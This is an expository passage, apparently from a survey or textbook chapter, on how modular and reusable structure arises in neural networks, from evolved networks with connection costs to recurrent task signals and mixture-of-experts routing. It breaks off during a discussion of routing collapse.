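In simulated evolution, a program scores every network in a population, makes more copies of the higher-scoring ones and randomly changes the copies. Kashtan and Alon (2005) used this method to test whether modules evolve when the goal keeps switching between different combinations of the same sub-goals. One task from this line of work uses a "retina" of eight pixels. Certain patterns on the left four pixels count as an object, as do slightly different patterns on the right four. Under one goal, the network must output yes if both sides contain an object, while under the other, an object on either side is enough.

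Alternating goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly after each switch, while a constant goal produced non-modular networks that took longer to adapt to a new goal.

The retina task shows why modules help when goals change. Let L be 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 if not, let R be the same for the right, and let the network answer yes when its output is at least zero. The output L + R − 1.5 gives the right answer for "both sides", and L + R − 0.5 gives it for "either side". A network with separate detectors for L and R can switch between these goals by changing only the constant, while a network without them may need many changes. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching moves the population towards networks that are a short distance from good solutions to every goal, and that these networks tend to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution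 of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and suggests why alternating goals can speed up evolution.

A left detector that serves both goals is an example of reuse. But each side still has its own detector, and switching between goals does not favour merging the two. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), the effect also appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network.

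### A charge for each connection

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal constant and added a connection cost instead. They evolved networks on the "both sides" task for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. A network's performance was the share of all 256 pixel patterns it classified correctly, and its cost was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections. Performance always counted in selection, while cost counted only a quarter of the time. They then switched networks with perfect scores to the other goal to see how fast these networks adapted.

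| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

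The connection cost improved accuracy, perhaps because smaller networks have fewer connections to tune by random mutation. Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone does not produce modules. Among the perfect networks with low connection costs, however, lower cost was associated with higher modularity.

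Several controls support this explanation. Counting connections instead of measuring their length had the same effect, but replacing the connection cost with a random number did not. Q was still 0.35 when the pixels were scattered so that those from the left half were no longer grouped together.

Some of the increase in Q comes from tidier wiring alone. Q also rose on a task with no separable halves, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on, although it stayed lower than on the retina task. Units that solve one half of the retina task are better evidence of functional separation, but they appeared in fewer than half of the runs.

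In another test, the network had to compute five separate exclusive-ors, each of which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With a connection cost, nearly every run produced a separate module for each exclusive-or. These networks clearly separated the five problems but did not reuse a shared part, since each module was another copy of the same operation.

A connection cost does not necessarily favour merging such copies. A single-unit adder needs two connections in and one out, so two adders need six. One adder that serves both pairs of inputs also needs six, four in and two out, plus the connections that switch between the pairs. Sharing saves connections only if the shared part is large compared with the routing it needs. If each adder had another 100 connections inside it, two copies would need 206, and a shared one would need 106 plus the switching.

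Connection costs can also produce modules made of smaller modules. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) found that this hierarchy did not evolve without a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

### From mutation to gradients

These results may not carry over to gradient descent. Suppose that switching goals requires ten particular changes, each with a 1% chance of occurring in an offspring. All ten would occur together in one offspring out of 10²⁰, so evolution has to collect them a few at a time, which is difficult if the networks along the way perform worse. Networks that can switch goals with one change therefore have a large advantage. Gradient descent computes a direction for every weight, so it can make all ten changes in a single step, which leaves tangled networks at less of a disadvantage.

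Even in simulated evolution, the way weights change affects whether networks become modular or sparse. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that a common kind of mutation, which adds random numbers to weights, does not produce modular or sparse networks except in special situations. Gradient descent also adds to weights, though not at random.

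A connection cost also has to take a different form, because the number of connections stays the same when a weight changes slightly and so has no useful gradient. Researchers often penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead (an L1 penalty). Early attempts to obtain modules through learning instead of evolution had mixed results. Clune and colleagues mention one learning algorithm that produced more modular networks when it also minimised connection length, but the result did not replicate with other learning algorithms.

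Training on several tasks in turn is the closest equivalent of alternating goals under gradient descent. When Sandbrink and colleagues did this, separate modules formed only when the network had gates that changed quickly and were penalised.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on four tasks in sequence and repeated the cycle ten times. In "Go", the network must choose the stronger of two noisy signals, and in "Anti" the weaker. The other two tasks add a delay before the answer. Like the retina goals, these tasks combine shared sub-goals, but a plain recurrent network still quickly forgot earlier tasks. Its gradients for Go were about as similar to those for Anti as to those for delayed Go, so gradient similarity did not reflect which tasks shared a rule.

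A network forgot less when it followed Dale's principle, meaning that each unit either excited all the units it connected to or inhibited all of them. The gradients for the two Go tasks were similar, while those for Go and Anti were almost unrelated. Wang and colleagues also recorded how the weights changed when training moved from delayed Go to delayed Anti, then added this change to a network that had just trained on Go. The network's answers shifted towards Anti, which is some evidence of reuse because a change learned with a delay also helped reverse the rule without one.

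On 20 tasks trained together, the constrained network was as accurate as the plain one, and its wiring was sparser and more modular. Some of this sparsity comes from the design. Each connection strength is the positive part of a number initialised randomly around zero, so about half of the connections start at exactly zero and receive no gradient while they stay there.

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* offers a more direct comparison of recurrent networks trained on one task, on several tasks at once, or on several introduced one after another. Training on several tasks made the wiring more modular, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Introducing them one after another increased modularity most, and these networks also performed better after selective pruning. This supports the idea that changing demands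 favour modular wiring under learning as well as evolution. The results don't show whether the tasks share parts, since modular wiring could contain shared operations or separate copies.

Modular wiring may help with later tasks even if the network keeps none of its learned weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues (2026) that a learned modular pattern of connections improved later learning after they reset the weights, particularly when capacity was limited.

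### Two modules joined by a few links

Researchers can build modular wiring into a network, rather than wait for it to emerge, and check whether the parts specialise. Béna and Goodman did this in the two-digit experiment described earlier, where each half of the network sees one digit and the pair's parity determines which digit to report. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they repeated the experiment with modules of 25 units and varied the data, resources and architecture.

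If each module is fully connected inside and a fraction *p* of the possible links between the modules exists, then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Even a Q of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5, corresponds to *p* = 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible links in each direction. Those links can carry far more than the one bit a module needs to send.

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to read each digit from each module's activity. The score is 1 if each module reveals only its own digit and 0 if both modules reveal both digits equally well. They also measured specialisation by removing a module, and by comparing a module's activity across examples in which one digit stayed the same. Specialisation was weak on all three measures until Q came close to its maximum.

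With very few links, accuracy fell to about 60%, which Béna and Goodman (2024) call slightly above chance in the preprint of the study. A network that recognised both digits but guessed which one to report would be right about half the time. The modules therefore specialised most when they were hardly working together.

Specialisation also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because either digit gave a lot of information about the other. When the modules received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set, they specialised more.

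Which resource had to be scarce for the modules to specialise depended on the architecture. When each module received only its own image, the number of links mattered most. When both modules received both images, they specialised less, and the number of units mattered most. They divided the work only when a module was too small to recognise both digits. A five-unit bottleneck before the output and a shared output layer each increased specialisation. With separate outputs, one module often determined all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits.

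Scarcity had the opposite effect in the shuffled-digit experiment of Csordás and colleagues, where tasks began to share weights when a layer filled up. This is probably because every task in that experiment could use the same later layers, so sharing saved weights, whereas a shortage of links in Béna and Goodman's two-module network blocks the communication that sharing would require. When both modules specialise on digits from the same set, the network has learned to recognise digits twice, much like a network with two adders. The shortage of links therefore produced more separation but less reuse.

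Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single pair of images. In networks with many links, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and it kept falling if the images contained noise that changed at each step. Measuring specialisation only at the end could therefore miss an earlier stage when the modules worked separately.

### Charging for distance

In an ordinary fully connected layer, a unit's position has no meaning. Two units can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing what the network computes. Brain-inspired modular training gives units positions in space and charges more for long connections. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied it to a recurrent network with 400 hidden units on a 20 × 20 grid, trained on 20 tasks based on animal experiments. The loss was

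error + λ × (sum of |w| + A × sum of distance × |w|)

The first sum is the L1 penalty on the network's weights. The second covers only the connections among the hidden units. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and A sets how much distance matters. With A = 1, as in the paper's main example, a connection between neighbours is penalised at 1.05 times its weight, and one between opposite corners at 2.9 times. The training program also swaps units when this shortens the connections, because gradient descent could otherwise settle on an accurate network with long ones.

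Only about 100 units remained important after training. Liu and colleagues grouped them by how strongly their activity varied in each task. Units in the same group sat closer together than in random rearrangements of the same network, but not when the network was trained with an L1 penalty alone or with no penalty. Recurrent networks trained on such tasks can form functional groups without a distance penalty, so the penalty's clearest effect was to place each group's units close together. Neither this arrangement nor the grouping by activity shows that a group performs the same operation in several tasks.

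For a given wiring length or number of active units, the networks with tidier wiring made fewer errors than those with the L1 penalty alone. When Liu and colleagues arranged the units in a line instead of a grid, the two methods did about equally well, both on these tasks and on a harder set of 84 tasks.

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023) also shows that wiring can be modular without each unit having a single function. Its networks occupied a three-dimensional space with limited communication and developed modular "small-world" wiring, in which most connections are local but any two units are only a few steps apart. Units with similar functions sat near each other, yet the networks used an energy-efficient mixed-selective code, in which individual units respond to more than one task variable. Béna and Goodman add that both spatial methods needed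 an extra regularisation or optimisation technique for modules to emerge, so a connection cost alone may not be enough.

### Sparsity in networks with several tasks

Sparsity can also affect function in networks whose units have no positions. Shi and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to compute five rules at the same time: *a*+*b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a*+*b*). The rules shared inputs but had separate outputs. After training, they silenced each weight in turn and measured the effect on each rule. They kept the weights that mattered most to one rule, up to a quarter of each weight matrix, and removed the rest.

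With no penalty, this reduced network performed its rule imperfectly. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, it needed far fewer weights and was nearly as accurate on its rule as the full network, but did worse on the other rules. These accuracies are relative to the same trained network before any weights were removed, so they do not measure how much accuracy was lost to the penalty itself.

Shi and colleagues also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on particular rules. For the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with a stronger one. Doubling the stronger penalty did not raise the score further. The first block remained only weakly specialised, and many of its weights were important for several rules.

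Penalising the squares of the weights worked less well. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the weight, so the penalty has little effect on small weights. The gradient of an L1 penalty stays the same size until the weight reaches zero, so it can remove a connection that contributes little to any rule.

The result is sharing near the inputs and separation near the outputs, which agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that sharing depends largely on where inputs enter and outputs leave.

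Shi and colleagues also extracted parts of the trained network and connected them through different pathways. Without changing the learned weights, they got the reconnected parts to perform a composite computation that the original network had learned. The parts are therefore reusable, at least when researchers supply the connections. This does not show whether the original network uses one adder for both *a*+*b* and *a*(*a*+*b*).

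### Making groups compete

Researchers can also directly penalise the information shared between groups of units. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) reports on recurrent networks trained with such a penalty on two predefined groups. One task required the network to remember two independent signals. The groups specialised with the penalty, and their functions separated before their connections did. Without it, the units developed mixed selectivity, even though the task divided into two parts.

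Groups can also compete for inputs, as in the photograph experiment from *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* mentioned earlier, where specialisation cost little accuracy. The method divides a layer into 4, 8 or 16 groups and lets only the most active group handle each image. The activity of all other groups becomes zero. To encourage useful competition, training adds a term to the loss:

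average of H(q for each image) − H(average q over all images)

Here q is the set of probabilities of choosing each group, and H is entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and highest when all groups are equally likely. With four groups, the term is zero if every image goes to the same group, because both entropies are zero. It is also zero if every image is equally likely to go to any group, because both entropies are ln 4. If each image has one clear choice and the images are split equally among the four groups, the term falls to −ln 4, about −1.39. Minimising this term therefore favours confident choices that differ between images, and it doesn't require class labels.

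Images from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. With more groups, the division became finer but still followed meaningful categories.

A control experiment used the same competitive term but kept all the groups active during training. The groups still came to prefer particular classes, but each worked poorly without the others. The groups had to operate one at a time during training to become independent.

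The competition allows related classes to share a group, but it may also create duplicate features, because only the chosen group in a layer learns from the classification error on an image. If dogs and vehicles go to different groups, any feature that both need must form separately in each group unless an earlier, shared layer already provides it.

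## How recurrent networks adapt a shared behaviour to different tasks

A recurrent network can avoid duplicate features by using the same weights for every task and adding a constant signal that identifies the current one. At each step, it updates its activity by the rule

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t) + r_k)

Here h is the list of unit activities, x is the input, W and U are the learned weights, and φ is the function each unit applies to its total input. The signal r_k contains one number per unit and is constant throughout a trial of task *k*. Switching tasks changes r_k but not W.

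A strongly negative entry in r_k can keep a unit almost silent, which has the same effect as closing a gate. Smaller changes to r_k shift the states in which the network can settle.

### One unit that remembers or forgets

In one example, a single unit has W = 2, U = 2 and φ = tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The unit starts at zero and receives an input of 1 or −1 for one step, then no further input. To store which input it received, the unit has to keep its activity different in the two cases.

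A fixed point is an activity h that the update leaves unchanged, so h = tanh(2h + r). It is stable if nearby activities move towards it and unstable if they move away.

| Task signal r | Stable fixed points | Unstable fixed point | Can the unit remember the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 and 0.96 | 0 | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.93 and 0.97 | −0.20 | yes |
| 1 | 0.99 | none | no |

The weights are the same in both tasks. With r = 0, an input of −1 sends the unit to −0.96, where it stays. With r = 1, the same input sends it to −0.76, but over the next four steps its activity rises to −0.48, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.99. An input of 1 also leaves it at 0.99, so its activity no longer shows which input it received.

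As r rises from zero, the negative stable point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet at h = −0.71 when r = 0.53, where the slope of tanh(2h + r) with respect to h equals 1, and disappear at larger r. A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. The task signal only adjusts the memory until r reaches 0.53, and removes it beyond that value.

### Groups of units that serve several tasks

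Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks based on animal experiments. In many of them, the network receives a direction on a circle and must respond with a direction. Depending on the task, it responds in the same direction ("Pro") or the opposite one ("Anti"), either immediately or from memory. In some of these tasks, it must pick the stronger of two stimuli.

Each unit's contribution to a task was measured by its task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across the stimuli within that task. Units with similar variances across the 20 tasks formed groups. Silencing a group impaired tasks that had a computation in common and left the others largely intact. One group, for instance, specialised in the Anti tasks. The groups therefore corresponded to shared components more than to individual tasks.

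Two tasks, A and B, can be compared with the fractional task variance of each unit:

FTV = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit that varies only in A scores 1, one that varies only in B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the unit varies three times as much in A as in B.

Whether groups formed depended mainly on the activation function φ. Groups were common with ReLU and with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, but rare with tanh.

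### Shared dynamical motifs

The groups show where a shared component is, but not how it works. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined this in networks trained on 15 of the tasks with simplified inputs. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, such as the stimulus, memory or response period, so one can search for the fixed points of each period separately. (These networks move only a fifth of the way towards their new activity at each step, which slows them down but leaves the fixed points in the same places.)

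Driscoll and colleagues use the term *dynamical motif* for activity around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation. To store a direction, the networks used a ring attractor, a circle of approximate fixed points. Activity that strays from the ring returns to it but can rest anywhere along it, so its position can store an angle. To store which of two categories a stimulus belonged to, the networks used two stable points. An unstable point between two stable ones can serve as a decision boundary, because activity on either side moves away from it.

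In the MemoryPro task, the network must remember a direction and later respond with it. The stimulus moves the network's activity to a place that depends on the direction. When the stimulus disappears, the activity settles at the corresponding point on a ring. During the memory period, the ring lies in dimensions of activity that don't affect the output, so the network does not respond yet. When the fixation input drops from 1 to 0, the ring rotates into dimensions that do affect the output, so the same ring that held the memory now produces the response.

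To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed one task's signal into the other's in 20 small steps and located the fixed points at each step. They counted a motif as shared if the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability. In the one-unit example, changing r from 0 to 0.2 would pass this test, but changing it from 0 to 1 would fail for the negative memory state, which disappears on the way.

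A network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring for both tasks. For a given stimulus, there were two stable points with an unstable point between them. The task signal shifted the unstable point slightly, so the network's activity went to one stable point in the Pro task and to the other in the Anti task. From there, it entered the ring at the stimulus direction in Pro and at the opposite direction in Anti. The tasks differ only in how the stimulus determines the position on the ring.

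In the 15-task networks, two category tasks shared their memory states and their decision boundary. Some other pairs of tasks did not share parts in this way. For example, the relevant fixed point jumped as the task signal was moved from DelayAnti, which requires an opposite response after a delay, to ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction. A jump is weaker evidence against sharing than a smooth transition is for it, because another path between the two signals might avoid the bifurcation that caused the jump.

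A trained network can also remove a memory in the way the single unit does. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) varied the fixation signal in another 15-task network during MemoryPro. The network's activity retained the stimulus on a ring when the signal was near 1, but collapsed towards one stable point when the signal was 0. However, a ring remained at 0 in the network that Driscoll and colleagues trained on MemoryPro alone.

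Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. In the shuffled-digit experiment of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, tasks shared few weights until a layer filled up. One likely reason for the difference is that the 15 tasks used by Driscoll and colleagues all have the same stimulus inputs and outputs, which fits the results of Csordás and colleagues for addition and multiplication. A ring that forms for one task is already connected to the inputs and outputs that another task uses, so only the task signal has to differ. Driscoll and colleagues attribute the motifs to the common sub-tasks in their training set and add that gradient descent may also play a role, as the race argument would suggest.

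*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a different set of tasks. Its networks learned a shared two-dimensional sheet of fixed points that kept the underlying variables separate. The paper suggests that training on several tasks stops a network from keeping only the information that any one of them needs.

### Silencing a motif

Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by how much their activity varied in each period of each task, then silenced one group at a time for whole trials. One group varied mainly during delayed responses, and silencing it impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, silencing this group hardly moved the fixed points of the stimulus period, but it kept the ring from rotating far enough into the output directions during the response period. Silencing a group that varied in the Anti tasks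 left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

The fixed points add evidence of reuse beyond the loss of accuracy, because they show that the same step fails in each task. However, the groups match the motifs only loosely. The number of groups depends on a threshold in the clustering method, and Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two neighbouring groups together to remove each kind of memory.

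They found this separation surprising because nothing in training was meant to produce modules. But their main networks combined softplus units, whose activity is never negative, with a penalty on squared activity. Dorrell and colleagues found that separate units can save energy under these conditions. Tanh networks had similar clusters of tasks, but the clusters did not correspond to individual units.

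### Learning a new task through its signal

If a network already has the motifs for a new task, it may need only a new task signal, r_k. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks on some tasks, freezing all the weights, and then training only the task signal for MemoryAnti. In a network with 256 units, this means training 256 numbers, while W alone contains 65,536. Performance on the old tasks cannot drop, because the training changes nothing they use.

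| Tasks learned first | What they provide | Learning MemoryAnti through its signal |
|---|---|---|
| all 14 others | all the motifs it needs | fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | opposite response, memory | about as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | memory only | slow and variable |
| none | nothing | slow or unsuccessful |

The second row is the best evidence for recombination because its task requires an opposite response from memory, while DelayAnti requires only the opposite response and MemoryPro only the memory. Tracing the fixed points confirmed that the network used DelayAnti's motif during the stimulus and MemoryPro's ring afterwards.

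In the third row, the networks could still learn the task. They reused the ring, but the new signal produced a stimulus motif that the earlier tasks had not used, so a task signal can do more than select among learned behaviours. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) extends this to networks with random, untrained recurrent weights. Constant inputs moved the network between regimes with different pairs of possible outcomes, and each regime could implement a different binary choice. The comparison between rows and the fixed-point analysis are therefore important, because success with frozen weights is not enough to show that a network has reused something it learned.

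Driscoll and colleagues held out each task in turn and trained networks on the others first. This earlier training sped up early learning on nearly every held-out task. For two matching tasks that needed their own motifs, adjusting only the signal that identifies the task gave a worse final result than training every weight.

A network can sometimes perform a task without further training when the signals for other tasks are combined. Yang and colleagues added the signal for a delayed Pro response to the Anti signal and subtracted the signal for an ordinary Pro response. The network then performed the delayed Anti task well. A similar sum failed for a family of matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relations between tasks in this additive form. Driscoll and colleagues say it remains unclear why adding signals works as often as it does.

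A task signal could also adapt shared weights by scaling them instead of adding a constant to each unit's total. In the one-unit example, reducing W from 2 to 0.5 removes both memory states and returns the unit to zero, whichever input it received. In *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics*, Vedovati and Ching (2024) compare signals that change the excitability of units with signals that change the strength of connections. They examine how well each method works when the task signal is ambiguous and how efficiently each fits several tasks into a network of limited size.

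### Modules that are not groups of units

In tanh networks, the modules may be directions of joint activity instead of groups of units. Suppose two units carry two variables, *a* and *b*:

| Activity of the two units | What separates *a* from *b* |
|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | nothing needs to change |
| (*a*+*b*)/√2 and (*a*−*b*)/√2 | a rotation of 45 degrees (with one sign reversed) |
| *a*+*b* and *b* | subtracting the second activity from the first |

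In the second row, both units respond to both variables, but *a* and *b* lie in perpendicular directions of joint activity, so rotating the axes separates them. In the third row, the directions are only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. Separating them requires a linear map that also stretches or slants the space.

Saha and colleagues defined three levels of modularity. At each level, they transform a network's activity h into z = Qh and divide z into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. The levels differ in which matrices Q they allow. At the unit level, Q may only reorder the units. At the orthogonal level, it may rotate the activity, and at the linear level it may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. Each level allows every Q that the previous level allows.

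For recurrent networks, they train Q so that a simple linear readout can produce task A's answers from the first part of z and task B's from the second. They then test the parts by ablation. At every step, they transform the activity, set one part to zero, transform it back and let the network continue. The score is

DDI = smaller intended loss of accuracy − larger unintended loss

with negative values set to zero. DDI stands for double dissociation index.

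One experiment gave networks noisy evidence about both motion and colour, with a signal for which one to report. Averaged over ten tanh networks, the accuracies were:

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 87% |
| motion part | 51% | 84% |
| colour part | 85% | 56% |
| remainder | 72% | 72% |

The intended losses are 36 and 31 percentage points and the unintended losses are 3 and 2, so the index is 0.31 − 0.03 = 0.28. Reordering or rotating the units gave an index of almost zero. Removing the remainder hurt performance on both tasks about equally, which suggests that the remainder contains something the tasks share, or redundant information about each.

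Saha and colleagues also found the single direction from which a linear readout could best predict the motion evidence, and the equivalent direction for colour. The predictions explained about three quarters of the variance, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network evidently did not depend on those directions alone.

They then trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks from the 2019 experiment and compared two that have little in common: responding opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus network, 74% of units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network. The dissociation scores were:

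| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| units, chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| general linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore had separable functions that an analysis of single units would have missed. Small differences in the table mean little, because the search for Q does not always find the best solution. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best possible linear score cannot be lower than the best score after rotation, but the linear score reported for the softplus network was lower.

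A high score for unrelated tasks is evidence of separation, but it does not measure reuse. When two tasks used the same comparison but one added a delay or a distracting second input, even the best linear map scored no more than about 0.05. We would expect such low scores if the tasks shared a part, but a failed search would also produce them. A better test of reuse would remove the comparison and the memory separately. If the tasks share the comparison, removing it should impair both, while removing the memory should impair only the delayed task.

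### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to trained vision and language models, but their evidence comes from retrieval rather than ablation. For vision, they redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings and trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one part of z and images with the same style close together in the other. They then found each test image's nearest neighbours in each part.

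In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content part. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 at the unit level. For content, the corresponding ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02. Most other vision models showed the same order, but the ResNet family separated style poorly at every level.

The language experiments used sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words and sentences that had the same grammatical pattern but different meanings. In GPT-2 XL and two smaller models, rotations and linear maps separated grammar from meaning much better than reordering units did. Some of the separation for meaning may come from shared wording, because paraphrases often repeat words from the original.

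These results show that the information can be separated, but the models may not use it separately, as the motion and colour directions illustrate. The corresponding test for GPT-2 XL would be to remove the grammar part and check whether the model makes grammatical errors while still handling meaning.

### Can the transformation create the separation?

A flexible enough transformation might find two separable parts in almost any activity, particularly because training rewards this. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. They also relearned the maps with shuffled answers. The average index was 0.26 for the original maps, 0.01 for those relearned with shuffled answers and 0.001 for the random maps.

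Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base brought retrieval close to chance as well. Another control was to try to separate the content of digit pictures from the digit category. The method failed, as it should, because content already determines the category. The low scores for tasks with a shared comparison are also evidence that the method cannot separate every pair of factors.

These controls make it unlikely that the transformation itself creates the separation, but the size of the scores is less certain. During training, the program regularly estimated how well each map dissociated the tasks and kept the best version. This selection favours high scores, although the final ablations used new trials. Saha and colleagues ran the random-map and shuffled-answer tests on the motion and colour networks, not on the networks that scored 0.37 and 0.47.

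## Networks built from modules: routers and experts

A designer can also build modules into a network instead of looking for them after training. The network then has to learn what each module does and, usually, when to use it. As in the addition task, the loss does not determine whether the modules specialise. If two groups of units could each learn addition, training might assign one pair of numbers to each group, use one group for both pairs and leave the other idle, or have each group contribute half of every sum.

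### Scores, selection and a weighted sum

Salatiello describes a modular network as one function that routes the input to modules and another that combines their outputs. With soft routing, every module runs and contributes a share of the output. Gradient descent can adjust the shares, but running every module takes a lot of computation. With hard routing, each module is either on or off, which saves computation, but an on-off choice has no useful gradient.

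The mixture of experts, now a common design for large language models, combines the two. Each layer of a standard transformer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces it with *E* parallel networks, called experts, and a small router. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the steps. The router multiplies the token's internal vector x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score h_i for each expert. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

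g_i = e^(h_i) / (sum of e^(h_j) over all experts)

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the selected experts

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* = 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. The other two experts do not run, so they get no gradient from this token. The router still gets one, because the loss depends smoothly on the weights 0.64 and 0.24.

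The model can therefore have many more weights than it uses at once. Lasy and colleagues cite models that use only 2–15% of their weights for each token.

### Collapse and balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to use only a few experts, which researchers call collapse. Small initial differences are enough to cause it, for much the same reason that a shared pathway grows faster than private ones. Suppose two experts are small linear networks like the pathways in that argument, and either could handle every example. One receives 60% of the examples and the other 40%. By the time the first expert's strength has grown a thousandfold, the second's has grown only a hundredfold. The first expert now gives better answers, so the router can lower the loss by sending it even more examples.

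To prevent collapse, developers usually add a term to the loss that evens out the use of experts. When the router selects one expert per token, a common form is

balance = E × Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the share of tokens in a batch (the set of examples behind one weight update) that go to expert *i*, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert over the batch. With four experts, the term equals 1 if all four receive equal shares and 4 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. Because f_i comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient, but P_i does, and the larger f_i is, the harder the term pushes P_i down. Training multiplies the term by a small number so that it does not overwhelm the main loss.

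Using experts evenly does not imply that they specialise, since a router that picked experts at random would also score 1. The term can also discourage specialisation. If 40% of a batch is computer code, and one expert takes all of it while the other three share the rest equally, the term is at best 4 × (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 1.12, a small penalty. But if the whole batch is code, sending it all to one code expert gives the worst possible score of 4. To minimise the term, the router has to spread the code over all four experts.

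Lasy and colleagues use this argument to explain why experts may not divide by topic. A document mostly stays on one subject, so a small batch covers few subjects, and balancing the experts' load within it spreads each subject across experts. They note that the language model OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, a tiny fraction of its training data. But the argument depends on how many subjects a batch covers, and 4 million tokens probably cover many. The argument would be stronger for a model whose developers balance smaller portions of each batch separately.

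The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes other remedies, such as routers that sometimes choose modules at random early in training and rewards for varied choices. It also warns that modules can fit subsets of the examples independently, which makes it easier for them to learn noise. According to *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019), collapse and this kind of overfitting are related in every form of modular learning.

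### Learned routing against correct routing

In a language model, nobody knows what the correct division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore invented tasks with a known one. In the simplest, the network receives two numbers and a label that says which rule applies, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers. There are between 2 and 32 rules, and a modular network has exactly one module per rule. They compared four designs:

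| Design | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | nothing (one undivided network) |
| Modular | a confidence score that each module computes from the numbers and the label |
| Modular-op | a learned router that receives only the label |
| GT-Modular | the researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

They trained about 20,000 networks, including recurrent and attention-based versions. The networks given the correct routing performed best most often, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the routing usually beat the undivided ones, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the undivided networks did about as well or sometimes better.

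Mittal and colleagues measured collapse partly by how little the network used its least active module:

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

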